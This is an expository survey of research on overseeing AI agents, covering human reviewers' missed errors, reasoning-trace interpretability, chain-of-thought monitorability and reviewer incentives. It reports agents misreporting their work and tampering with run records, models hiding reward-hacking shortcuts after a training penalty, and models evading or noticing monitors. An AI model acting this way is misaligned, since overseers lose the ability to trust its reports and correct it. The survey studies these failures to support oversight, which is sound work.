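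The intervals are very wide. For accuracy, the interval runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, so the study cannot establish that the new interface makes no difference. The interval for speed includes zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes it. The confidence result rests on 11 missed errors per interface. The calculation treats these errors as independent, but some came from the same people, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

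By the usual rule, a study in which 12 people try both interfaces needs an effect of about 0.9 or larger to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.18 would take roughly 240 people, assuming each person's two scores are moderately correlated. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledged the low statistical power. The finding about confidence would be weak evidence on its own, but a second team found something similar with a different tool.

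### Two other displays

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) first examined 96 transcripts of web tasks and found that only a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. The rest included page loads, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Their tool, HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the pages the agent relied on, reopens them with the same searches and filters, and highlights the evidence. In one example, the user can see that the agent looked for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and can correct the location on the spot.

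Fourteen people checked eight answers each, half of them wrong, alternating between HANSEL and a display that showed the agent's answer, source links and list of steps. They had to submit the right answer themselves, so spotting an error without correcting it counted as a failure. When the agent was wrong, participants reached the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Their confidence across all tasks rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7 with HANSEL, a much clearer change than the one in accuracy.

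VibeTrace produced a far better result. This tool draws a coding agent's log as a graph and marks failed actions in red. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the ordinary log of OpenCode, a coding agent. Twenty people with experience of coding agents each answered ten questions, five with each display.

| Display | People | Correct without it | Correct with it | Time without it | Time with it |
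|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Magentic-UI interface | 12 | 73% | 77% | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| HANSEL | 14 | 75% | 82% | 168 seconds* | 130 seconds* |
| VibeTrace | 20 | 76% | 95% | 100 seconds | 44 seconds |

*Correctly answered tasks only.

The difference in accuracy probably comes from the task. VibeTrace's users answered multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Someone who is asked where the error is knows that there is one, and the options narrow the search. The developers who received a security hint in the experiments by Braz and colleagues had a similar advantage. HANSEL's users had to decide for themselves whether anything was wrong. When an agent searches the wrong city, every step works, so there is no failure for a display to mark in red.

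The studies all show that a display can save reviewers a lot of searching. HANSEL's users completed half of their successful checks without leaving the tool, compared with 2 of 42 without it. This explains much of the time saved, but it also makes users depend on the tool's selection of pages. In tests, HANSEL found 86% of the pages that people had marked as relevant. The missing pages could be the ones that show the error, and reviewers couldn't tell that from the pages displayed. Zhang and colleagues also saw some participants check that the agent had taken the expected actions, but not whether those actions were correct.

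All three teams tested tools they had built themselves. This makes the poor accuracy results somewhat more credible, because they had reason to hope for better ones.

### Where checking stops

A larger experiment followed people step by step to see where their checks failed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to do them. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests on two others, and contained a silent defect (a planted flaw that the supplied tests did not catch) on the remaining two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

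They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| How far the check got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
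| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this. Anyone who thought to try a charge followed by an equal refund would see the error at once, because the balance should be zero. In 29 of the 43 failures, people never ran a check aimed at a particular requirement.

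Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Some of the results also suggest inattention. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks in the second half were better aimed, though no more frequent. Practice may explain some of the improvement. One participant said that failing a task they thought had gone well made them suspect a trap. Another said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve more effort.

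Suspicion may also fade quickly. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call the result suggestive. If the result holds up, people reviewing a usually correct agent would probably be less suspicious when it makes a mistake, since most of its mistakes will follow correct work.

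The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on the choice of defects, because success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Still, each task involved a single short function and the researchers had designed the defects, so a more capable agent can't be the reason people missed them.

### Controlling the agent while it works

A person who oversees an agent during the task can also step in before it does damage. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people try four ways of sharing control with an agent on live websites. The four differed in how they divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved.

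The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions people encountered more reliably than it affected how well they corrected them. The agent took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success at intervening as much once such an action was visible. Planning therefore seems to have helped mainly by preventing problematic actions.

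Interviews and other qualitative evidence suggested that people stepped in when they could recognise that a risky moment called for their judgement, and that having the controls was not enough. The same problem appeared in the aquarium task, where participants could have taken over the browser and looked for the youth price, but half of those who received an estimate didn't know there was anything to look for.

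### Reading the reasoning trace

A reasoning trace looks like an explanation of how the model reached its answer, so reviewers may hope to find the source of an error there. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentences in a trace a later one depended on. To find the true answer, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else the same and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, it depended on the deleted sentence. In symbols, sentence t depends on sentence c if

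M(q, all sentences before t) ≠ M(q, all sentences before t except c)

where q is the question, M is the sentence the model writes next, and ≠ means a difference in meaning. The researchers removed the randomness from the model's output, so only the deletion could cause a change.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 multiple-choice questions about reasoning traces for school-level maths problems. Each question offered four earlier sentences, one of which was correct. Participants picked the correct one 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even on questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular choice was correct only about 40% of the time. Education and experience with AI did not help.

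In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the reader must choose which earlier sentence led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model moves on to what it should find first. A more natural choice is the sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the model doesn't need it, presumably because the same facts are still in the question.

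This example also shows how narrow the test is. Without the remark, the model would probably still have reached the correct total of 540 metres, so a sentence can determine what comes next without affecting the answer. A reviewer can recognise a false statement, or a stated plan to skip a test, without knowing which sentences caused which. The result matters more when a reviewer cites a sentence in the trace as the reason an agent did something, because this evidence suggests people are hardly better than chance at identifying such links. Whether the trace is a truthful record is a separate question.

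Even plain errors in a trace take a lot of work to find. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that traces were long, repetitive and badly organised, and that self-corrections and sudden jumps made it hard to connect a conclusion to its premises. Some started with the plan, while others went to the key assumptions or looked for repetition as a sign of difficulty. Several resorted to a web search or their own knowledge rather than relying on the trace alone.

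Reviewers often can't check an answer independently. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately recreated that situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave secondary-school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Five groups of 25 people saw different explanations, and everyone earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The figures below for wrong answers are calculated from the reported accuracy.

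| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only two. Overall accuracy rose from 54% to 60%, the same as with arguments on both sides. These results are more favorable to the traces than the paper's conclusion, which is that traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. That conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, which raised acceptance of wrong answers by about five points.

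The column of wrong answers matters most for a reviewer whose job is to stop bad work. Arguments on both sides lowered the figure in that column the most, by about six points, but with 25 people in each group, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Presenting both sides still deserves a larger test, because it gives the reader a possible objection to look into, which a trace that leads smoothly to its answer may not do.

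### Why a reasonable process persuades people

Six of the 12 participants in the Microsoft study of summaries accepted a wrong answer because, they said, the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

Checking the agent's process is sensible and sometimes worked. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, which the task required. But a reasonable-looking process is good evidence of a right answer only if wrong answers usually come from processes that look unreasonable. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are right and that 95% of the right ones come with a reasonable-looking process. If 30% of the wrong answers do too, seeing such a process raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to 76% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30)). If 90% of the wrong answers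 do, the chance rises only to 51%.

The browsing agents seem closer to the second case. Their plans were mostly sound, but they made errors in carrying them out, such as guessing a price, never scrolling to a section of a page, or searching in the wrong city. The plan alone doesn't distinguish a run with one of these errors from a successful one. This may be why people caught the fewest errors with the Flowchart, which shows the sequence of actions most clearly. Reviewers used to human colleagues may also expect bad results to come with a visibly confused method, and so trust a tidy one too much.

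People also tend to check what is easy to check. In the third Microsoft study, nine of the 12 participants verified things like arithmetic, and participants often missed an error elsewhere. The arithmetic can be correct even if the agent used the wrong price, but each successful check makes the whole answer feel safer.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green ticks in the new interface contributed to people's confidence in wrong answers. The researchers put a tick beside a requirement whenever the agent claimed in the transcript to have met it, even if the claim was false. An automatic summary based only on the transcript would have the same flaw.

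People are also less likely to examine a model's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found this by asking people to judge chains of reasoning that sometimes contained planted flaws. Those who missed a flaw trusted the model almost as much as those who saw sound reasoning, so a reviewer's trust can't be taken as a sign that the reasoning is sound.

Participants in the Microsoft studies asked for information that a smooth account of the process leaves out, such as the options the agent had not tried and the facts it had failed to find. One participant ranked the Specification first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two summaries conveyed more confidence than the work justified. However, the researchers prepared the summaries by hand. An automatic version would need the agent, or another model, to identify which statements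 were guesses.

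## Measurements of how much an agent's written record reveals

In most of the experiments so far, the evidence of an error was somewhere in front of the reviewer. When the record leaves it out, even a perfect reader fails. Suppose that a share s of flawed runs leave a record that looks just like the record of a sound run. A perfect reader flags every flawed run that left a sign, but cannot tell the others from sound runs, and so flags them at the false alarm rate, F. The best possible detection rate is therefore

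D = (1 − s) + s × F

If s is 30% and F is 5%, D is 71.5%. More time, skill or attention cannot raise it, but a fuller record can.

Researchers test models, rather than human readers, to find out how much an agent's written record reveals, a property they call monitorability. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), defines an agent as monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. The monitor is usually another language model that reads the agent's actions, its reasoning trace or both. A person reading the same text would also be limited by what it leaves out.

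Much of the hope for monitoring rests on the reasoning trace. Mikulik and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that because models reason in human language, a monitor can search the trace for an intention to misbehave. They also warned that this method misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to use it may be fragile.

### Solving problems without written working

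Models have to write out intermediate steps when a problem is too hard to solve in one go, and those steps are useful to a reviewer. In May 2026, Taylor expected these written steps to become less revealing as models needed them less. By December, the institute's tests showed that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than it had anticipated.

One test required models to solve maths problems without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the test managed only six-minute problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, explains that these times are estimates of how long a student who does well in maths competitions would need. They indicate how difficult the problems are, not how long the models took. METR's time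 horizon similarly expresses difficulty in human working time.

The nearly sevenfold increase is in what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, but a model with this ability may still write it out when allowed to. Competition problems also differ from an agent's usual work. Some bad decisions, such as skipping a test, take hardly any thought, so even the earlier models may not have needed to write them down. The new result matters more for misbehaviour that requires some reasoning.

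In a second test, the researchers told models to keep certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test shows that models can follow such an instruction, but 凤凰网科技 notes that the institute gave no figures on how often they leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

The trend may be less steady than comparing old and new models suggests. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning, and took this as good news for monitoring. But Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, scores higher than all current models on the benchmark for this ability. The model came out before the benchmark existed, and its ability went unnoticed because nobody had measured it.

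The institute also found that recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions.

A record can also change because a model suspects that somebody will read it. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. When OpenAI told agents that a monitor was watching, they wrote noticeably less. Shorter reasoning gives a reviewer less evidence, even if it isn't deceptive.

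### How training makes reasoning less revealing

OpenAI looked for the causes in several stages of model development. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) tracked two abilities that could make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what the reasoning contains. These abilities correspond to AISI's first two tests.

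The first ability improved as models got better at pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Researchers measure success at this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity before further training were better at reasoning without writing. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence from several sources that supports this finding.

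Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so developers are unlikely to give that up to keep traces informative. This blurs the distinction between a capability gap and a lack of information, because a more capable model may record less of its reasoning even if its reviewers could understand every step it left out. Better tools for observing the model might help in that case, but more capable reviewers would not.

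Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, a network that passes its intermediate results through the same layers repeatedly. This design lets a model do more computation before each token without any of the extra work appearing in the text.

Training on text written by other models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, could both increase a model's control over its reasoning. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's March result that control fell quickly with more training after pretraining. But the later finding is only that reinforcement learning can increase control, so the effect may depend on the kind of training.

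The researchers acknowledge that both abilities are imperfect proxies, because they show only what a model could leave out. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes more direct evidence from the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's safety document for the model. In OpenAI's standard tests, Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models.

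### Google's accidental penalty

Developers can also damage the record by mistake. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

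To estimate the effect, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small run that was not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%. Over the same run, features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen the fall in open discussion and thought the penalty was working.

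If those features track the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The model still acknowledged most of its shortcuts, but apparently in far fewer words. By the formula above, a perfect reader who saw only the reasoning and had a 5% false alarm rate could detect at most 89% of shortcuts at the start and 65% at the end.

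In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a frontier model. Google could count the silent shortcuts only because the solutions still contained signs of them. Reviewers who read the code as well as the reasoning could use the same signs if they knew what kind of shortcut to look for.

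### What agents' own reports leave out

Many developers see very little of an agent's reasoning. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents, 83% of them with Claude Code. Only 670 sessions contained any separate reasoning text, and the median passage was 40 characters long, so these passages were probably summaries. Developers usually get the agent's final report instead. The researchers compared these reports with the agents' stated plans and with logs of the 355,942 actions the agents had taken.

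On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. A low figure is expected, because a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a typical report could cover only about 7%.

They also gave a language model the report alone and asked it to list the types of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running something. They scored the list with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were right (precision) with the share of real actions that the list included (recall):

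F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average score was 0.20, where 1 is perfect, and the median was 0.14. A report that listed only four of 59 actions, all correctly, would score about 0.13, so the low scores mostly reflect how short the reports are. Brevity is also a weak warning sign, because reports from sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions.

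A more troubling result concerns agents that departed from their plans. On average they abandoned 28% of the steps they had stated. The researchers measured whether a report resembled the plan more than the work with

Rep = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|

where R, P and L are the sequences of action types in the report, the plan and the log, |R| is the length of the report's sequence, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence that two of them share in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but actually reads, edits and reads again. If it reports that it edited the file and ran the tests, both reported steps match the plan and only one matches the log. The score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a positive score means that the report is closer to the plan.

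The median score across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan over the log. But scores rose as the work departed further from the plan (a correlation of 0.55), which means reports were least faithful to the log when readers most needed to know that something had changed. A change of plan was not a sign of bad work, since developers were no more likely to correct the agent's code afterwards.

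In some reports, agents also claimed results that the log did not support. One agent stated that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another claimed to have created a pull request, but the log showed no such action. The study can't establish how common these claims are, because its automated check agreed with a human coder on only 56% of a sample of 99. But a reviewer can catch unsupported claims like these by checking the log, which is much easier than recovering a decision the agent never wrote down.

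### Where written reasoning still helps

Reasoning traces are still more useful than these results may suggest. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers found that monitors did better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only actions, and that longer traces were typically easier to monitor. Asking the model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the model's replies also helped. The tests included GPT-5 Thinking, which is older than Astra, so the size of the advantage from reading the reasoning may have changed.

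An agent's written record should reveal more to a reviewer on long tasks, because the agent probably has to write a good deal down. The newest agents can finish week-long (40-hour) tasks, which are 60 times as long as Astra's 40-minute maths problems, though the comparison is loose. Taylor and colleagues' institute still considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

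An agent can make a bad decision with little thought during a long task, so its trace may run to thousands of words without mentioning that decision. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. Long traces also raise the same problem that people had with long transcripts, though an AI monitor can at least read them in full.

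An agent's reasoning is sometimes more reliable than the log of its run. OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own runs, and transcripts in the Hugging Face incident contained falsified entries. According to 凤凰网科技, the agents' reasoning remained transparent in the attempts OpenAI reported, and METR found no evidence that agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning.

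Whether traces will stay useful is in dispute. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that monitoring them will probably never be easier than it is now, and that within a year they will very likely be unable to do the job developers currently give them. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, are more hopeful. They propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output, using mutual information:

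I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

I is the amount by which reading the reasoning (C) reduces uncertainty (H) about the output (Y). Google's accidental penalty gave the model a reason to stop mentioning shortcuts, but this reward does not depend on a monitor's verdict.

The method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, and also in models whose reasoning had not been degraded. The degradation in the three models came from compressing the reasoning, training against a monitor and training on synthetic documents. OpenAI linked silent reasoning to better pretraining instead, so the method may not recover reasoning that a model no longer needs to write down.

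## Studies of reviewers' attention and trust

Reviewers also miss evidence that is in the record. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer tick around a clock face and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps as the session went on. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, an article on aircraft automation, distinguishes this decline in vigilance from complacency, which affects people who supervise very reliable machines. Mackworth's watchers knew signals would come but had trouble staying alert for them. Operators of a system that fails once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure, so they see less reason to watch.

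The standard review of this research is Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Complacency appears in both experts and novices when other tasks compete for their attention, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, such as missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, such as following the machine's incorrect advice. It affects teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions don't prevent it.

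### Failing to look, and looking but deferring

One engineer might approve a flawed change without opening it. Another might read the change, doubt one line and approve it anyway, thinking that the agent probably knows best. The first engineer needs a reason to open the file, but the second has already read it and needs independent evidence about the line.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters, which Collins describes in *Human-AI collaboration*, seems to show mostly the first kind of failure. Recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its advice blindly and did not improve with practice. Those with a worse AI, which was right 75% of the time, stayed more alert and critical.

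Deferring is the likelier explanation in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial with doctors in Pakistan that ran from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers put serious errors into the ChatGPT suggestions offered to one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group offered correct suggestions. About 30% of the physicians never consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average effect. However, the gap between the groups reflects both the harm of bad advice and the benefit of good advice.

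*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, describes research which found that clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own view were more likely to defer to it, especially when it came with an explanation. This is a concern for code review because the reviewer nearly always starts from the agent's finished work and its description of what it did.

### Clicking through permission requests

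Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one command in a thousand were dangerous.

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests, although people who got through that many requests may have been faster clickers from the start.

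The commands were clearly dangerous, so a lack of understanding is a poor explanation. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers would probably be more careful on their own machines. But the rate was very low even early in the session, which suggests that most testers weren't reading the requests at all.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated check. The check blocked 89% of the same commands, but Anthropic gave no false alarm rate for it in this test. According to the published counts, the testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through, so adding them as a second layer would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers stopped 5% of the commands that the check missed and 15% of those it caught, so the two tended to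 miss the same commands.

People pay more attention to some requests than to others. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many of these rejections may reflect a change of mind or taste, but users who reject that many plans are reading at least some of them. Users also see plans less often than permission requests, and plans concern what the user wants, which the user knows best.

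Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users were more likely than new users to let an agent run without manual approval, but also interrupted it more often. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Over the same range, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in how experienced users oversee the agent, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

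This is plausible, and it may be a better use of attention than reading hundreds of routine commands. But people can interrupt only when they notice a problem. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A stuck agent is much easier to notice than a mistake in a command that runs without an error. The figures compare users with different amounts of experience, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting to begin with.

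### Why reliable agents make checking hard to pay for

Suppose that a check costs $50 of a reviewer's time, catches half of all errors, and that a missed error costs $10,000. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the detection rate, L is the cost of a missed error and c is the cost of the check. With these numbers, p has to be above 50 / (0.5 × 10,000), or 1%. When 5% of outputs are wrong, each check saves $250 on average. If the agent improves until 0.1% are wrong, each check saves $5 and still costs $50.

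Rarer errors may also be harder to catch, because reviewers who keep finding nothing stop looking carefully. If the detection rate fell from 50% to 10%, checking would be worthwhile only when more than 5% of outputs were wrong. So as an agent improves, its error rate falls, while the error rate needed to justify checking may rise.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon modelled an employer who wants careful checks but can't see how hard the reviewer works. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports that, in their model, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

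A formal version appears in Yin, Su and Li's *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). The AI is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer who makes effort e corrects an error with probability q(e). The final output is correct with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e))

A reviewer who makes no effort and simply submits the AI's answer is still right with probability 1 − p. Suppose the employer pays R for each correct output. A reviewer who minds only about money and effort will work up to the point where

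R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

The left side is the reviewer's gain from a little more effort, and the right side is the added burden of that effort. Because the error rate p multiplies the reward R, halving p means R must double to get the same effort.

In the $50 example, a careful check raises the chance of a correct output by only half the error rate, p, so the bonus must be at least $100/p.

| Outputs that are wrong | Average saving from a $50 check | Bonus needed per correct output |
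|---|---|---|
| 5% | $250 | $2,000 |
| 1% | $50 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | $5 | $100,000 |

The employer would pay this bonus almost every time, since almost every output is correct. At these stakes, an employer with a very reliable agent could stop checking. The paradox matters when errors are rare but very expensive. If a missed error costs $1 million and 0.1% of outputs are wrong, a $50 check is worth doing because it saves $500 on average. But a reviewer paid for accuracy would still need a $100,000 bonus to do it properly.

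Yin and colleagues proved that under any pay scheme that depends only on accuracy, including random spot checks, the pay needed grows without limit as p approaches zero, though possibly more slowly than 1/p. The proof assumes that pay can't go below zero, so fines could in theory avoid this result. But in the example, the fine for a missed error would also have to be $100,000, which few reviewers could pay, and even careful reviewers would sometimes owe it. The model leaves out professional pride and concern for reputation, which presumably explain why any review happens under an ordinary salary.

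In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) modelled workers who decide rationally how much to delegate and verify, and found that tiny differences in verification ability can lead to sharply different behaviour. In the $50 example, suppose that 1% of outputs are wrong and that reviewers bear the full costs and benefits. A reviewer who catches 55% of errors should check everything, because checking is worth its cost when more than 0.91% of outputs are wrong. For a reviewer who catches 45%, that threshold rises to 1.11%, so they should check nothing.

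Wharton advises using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose that 0.5% of all outputs are wrong, but 80% of the errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the work, such as changes to billing code. In that tenth, 4% of outputs are wrong and a check saves $200. In the rest, about 0.1% are wrong, and the reviewer can skip the checks. This works only if people can tell in advance where the agent is weak, which is difficult with near-human agents.

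### Making reviewers answer for what they approve

Many organisations try to keep reviewers alert by holding them responsible. Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, tested this approach in six experiments with 1,370 people. Participants played employees who had to accept or reject an AI's work and had the correct facts to check it against.

In the first experiment, an AI wrote four social media posts for a clothes shop. Two contained false statements, such as a claim that the shop was open 24 hours a day. The researchers told one group to check thoroughly, justify their decisions and submit the posts to a manager. They told the other group that a basic check was enough and that no manager would look at the posts. In the second, 160 retail workers received an AI summary of customer reviews, which included invented praise for the colour options. In the third, an AI-written email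 misstated the terms of a car dealer's offer.

People who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and people who reported more complacency accepted more false output. Each extra point of complacency multiplied the odds of accepting a false post by 1.6 to 1.75 in the first experiment and by 1.7 among the retail workers. In the experiment with the car dealer's email, low accountability was associated with complacency but not with a belief that the AI knew better, which fits a failure to check the output better than it fits deference to the AI.

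The link between accountability and actual mistakes is much weaker than those numbers suggest. The instructions changed how accountable people felt by 0.4 to 2.8 points, and each point had only a small effect on acceptance through complacency. If half of a group would accept a false output under strict instructions, the estimates from the three experiments imply that 52% to 57% would accept it under lax ones. Feeling accountable had no significant direct effect on acceptance in any experiment. Participants rated their own complacency, and the researchers did not randomly assign it, so people who had already decided to accept an output may have described themselves as complacent.

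In the later experiments, low accountability was linked to complacency mainly when the task was both complex and one of several urgent jobs, which matters for teams with long review queues. Complacent participants became less willing to check the AI's output when they believed their work was part of a team effort, but not when they believed they were working alone.

Le and Kunz also compared two ways of judging employees' performance, using a warranty claim in which the AI had overlooked a defect in the customer's television. Complacent people were more likely to accept the AI's error when the company judged employees on whether they had followed the procedure, but complacency made no detectable difference when it judged them on the result. Le and Kunz therefore recommend judging employees on results. But each participant reviewed only one claim, and the AI was always wrong, so the experiment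 can't test the prediction of Bastani and Cachon's model that paying reviewers for good results motivates them less as the AI's errors become rarer.

Holding reviewers responsible also does little when they can't see or control what the agent does, because they have little chance of preventing its mistakes. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that people can oversee a system effectively only if they understand it, can see its actions, can control its behaviour and can step in before a failure. They want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the burden with users.

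### Planted errors, rotation and delay

Planting test errors in real work has the best theoretical support. Yin and colleagues propose that the employer put errors into a small share of outputs and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. In the $50 example, the employer could plant errors in 5% of outputs and pay $2,000 for each correction. A careful reviewer, who corrects half of them, would earn an average of $50 per output (0.05 × 0.5 × $2,000), enough to cover the effort. The incentive depends on how many errors the employer plants, so it stays the same however reliable the agent becomes.

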